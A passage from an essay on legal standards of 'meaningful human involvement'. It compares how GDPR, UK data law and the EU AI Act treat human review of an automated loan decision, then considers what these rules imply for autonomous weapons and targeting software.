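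Suppose a bank's software recommends refusing a loan because it counts a debt that the applicant has already repaid. The file contains a letter that proves this. Three clerks might handle it:

- The *hasty clerk* can override the software but confirms every recommendation within seconds.
- The *powerless clerk* reads the letter and sees the mistake, but the software accepts only a confirmation.
- The *careful clerk* reads the letter and can change the result.

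| Rule | Hasty clerk | Powerless clerk | Careful clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated, so the bank needs an exception | Solely automated, so the bank needs an exception | Not solely automated |
| UK Act, with the ICO's draft criteria | Solely automated, so lawful with safeguards | Solely automated, so lawful with safeguards | Meaningful human involvement |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (from December 2027) | The software may comply | The software does not comply if its design blocks the override | The software may comply |

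The rules differ most clearly in the case of the hasty clerk. The developer may have done enough under Article 14 by supplying a clear screen, a warning about automation bias and a working override, but the review fails under data protection law because the clerk did not use them. The powerless clerk's review fails under every rule, although if the bank had switched off an override that the developer supplied, the fault would be in the bank's use of the software and not in the software's design.

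The careful clerk's case is harder if an outside agency produces the score. In the EU, the score may itself be an automated decision if banks nearly always follow it. In the UK, the clerk has to understand the system's logic and limitations, which is difficult if the agency treats them as trade secrets.

The UK rule also, oddly, gives a statutory right to human intervention to an applicant whose file the hasty clerk handled, but not to one whom the careful clerk refuses. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's public authorities, notes that decisions outside these rules often still require human review and transparency under other law. This reduces the difference between the two applicants, at least where public bodies make the decision.

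Although the British phrase attaches "meaningful" to *human involvement*, regulators have not taken it to describe only the human. The powerless clerk was attentive, informed and right, but that clerk's involvement still doesn't count as meaningful. The hasty clerk corresponds to version B of the lorry strike and the powerless clerk to version A, and both fail the test, as the joint reading requires.

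### What carries over to weapons

These rules show that a word as broad as "meaningful" can have legal consequences once somebody lists what it requires. Crootof imagined three states that disagreed about the phrase, and the ICO's criteria would settle their dispute in favor of State X, which requires informed approval of each action. State Z's view that programmers have already exercised enough control fails because design does not count, and State Y's view that an operator need only be able to watch and veto fails because a person has to assess each decision. State Y's view is close to the test that Parliament chose for the intelligence services, so lawmakers can write either standard into law.

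So far, regulators have done most of the interpreting of "meaningful". In SCHUFA the Court interpreted "decision", not "meaningful", and the British phrase "meaningful human involvement" has been fully in force for less than a year. Still, judges already apply words such as "reasonable" by considering lists of relevant circumstances, and the ICO's criteria would give them a similar list.

The reasoning in SCHUFA may be even more useful. Armies call programs that recommend targets "decision support", much as the company SCHUFA said its clients took the decisions. If officers strike nearly every target a program recommends, a court that followed the same logic would treat the recommendation as the decision and ask the program's makers and users to account for it. This would address CSIS's worry about rules that cover the drone but not the targeting software. The high rate of agreement would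 prove that the program largely determined the strikes, but not that they were wrong.

A requirement to review every decision would be much harder to apply to a ship under missile attack. The ICO's payment-card example suggests a partial solution, in which a crew sets a simple rule in advance, such as firing at anything that approaches above a certain speed. But a fast aircraft may also meet that rule, and shooting it down by mistake would kill the people aboard, whereas wrongly rejecting a card causes only inconvenience.

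The comparison fails most seriously because civilian decisions can often be reconsidered after they are made. OQ complained to the Hessian regulator in October 2018 and the Court ruled in December 2023, but even after five years a lender can reconsider a loan. Much of the protection in Article 22 and its British replacement depends on the chance to reconsider, because people use their rights to object, send evidence and obtain human intervention after the system has produced a result. Even where the British police may withhold these safeguards, for instance to protect national security, they have to reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement.

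The farm workers in the lorry would not know that a munition had selected them and could not ask anyone to correct the mistake. A later investigation could establish who was to blame and perhaps prevent another such strike. Weapons rules would therefore have to require human involvement before a decision takes effect, as the ICO does, without the British provision that lets an organisation offer a right of challenge instead.
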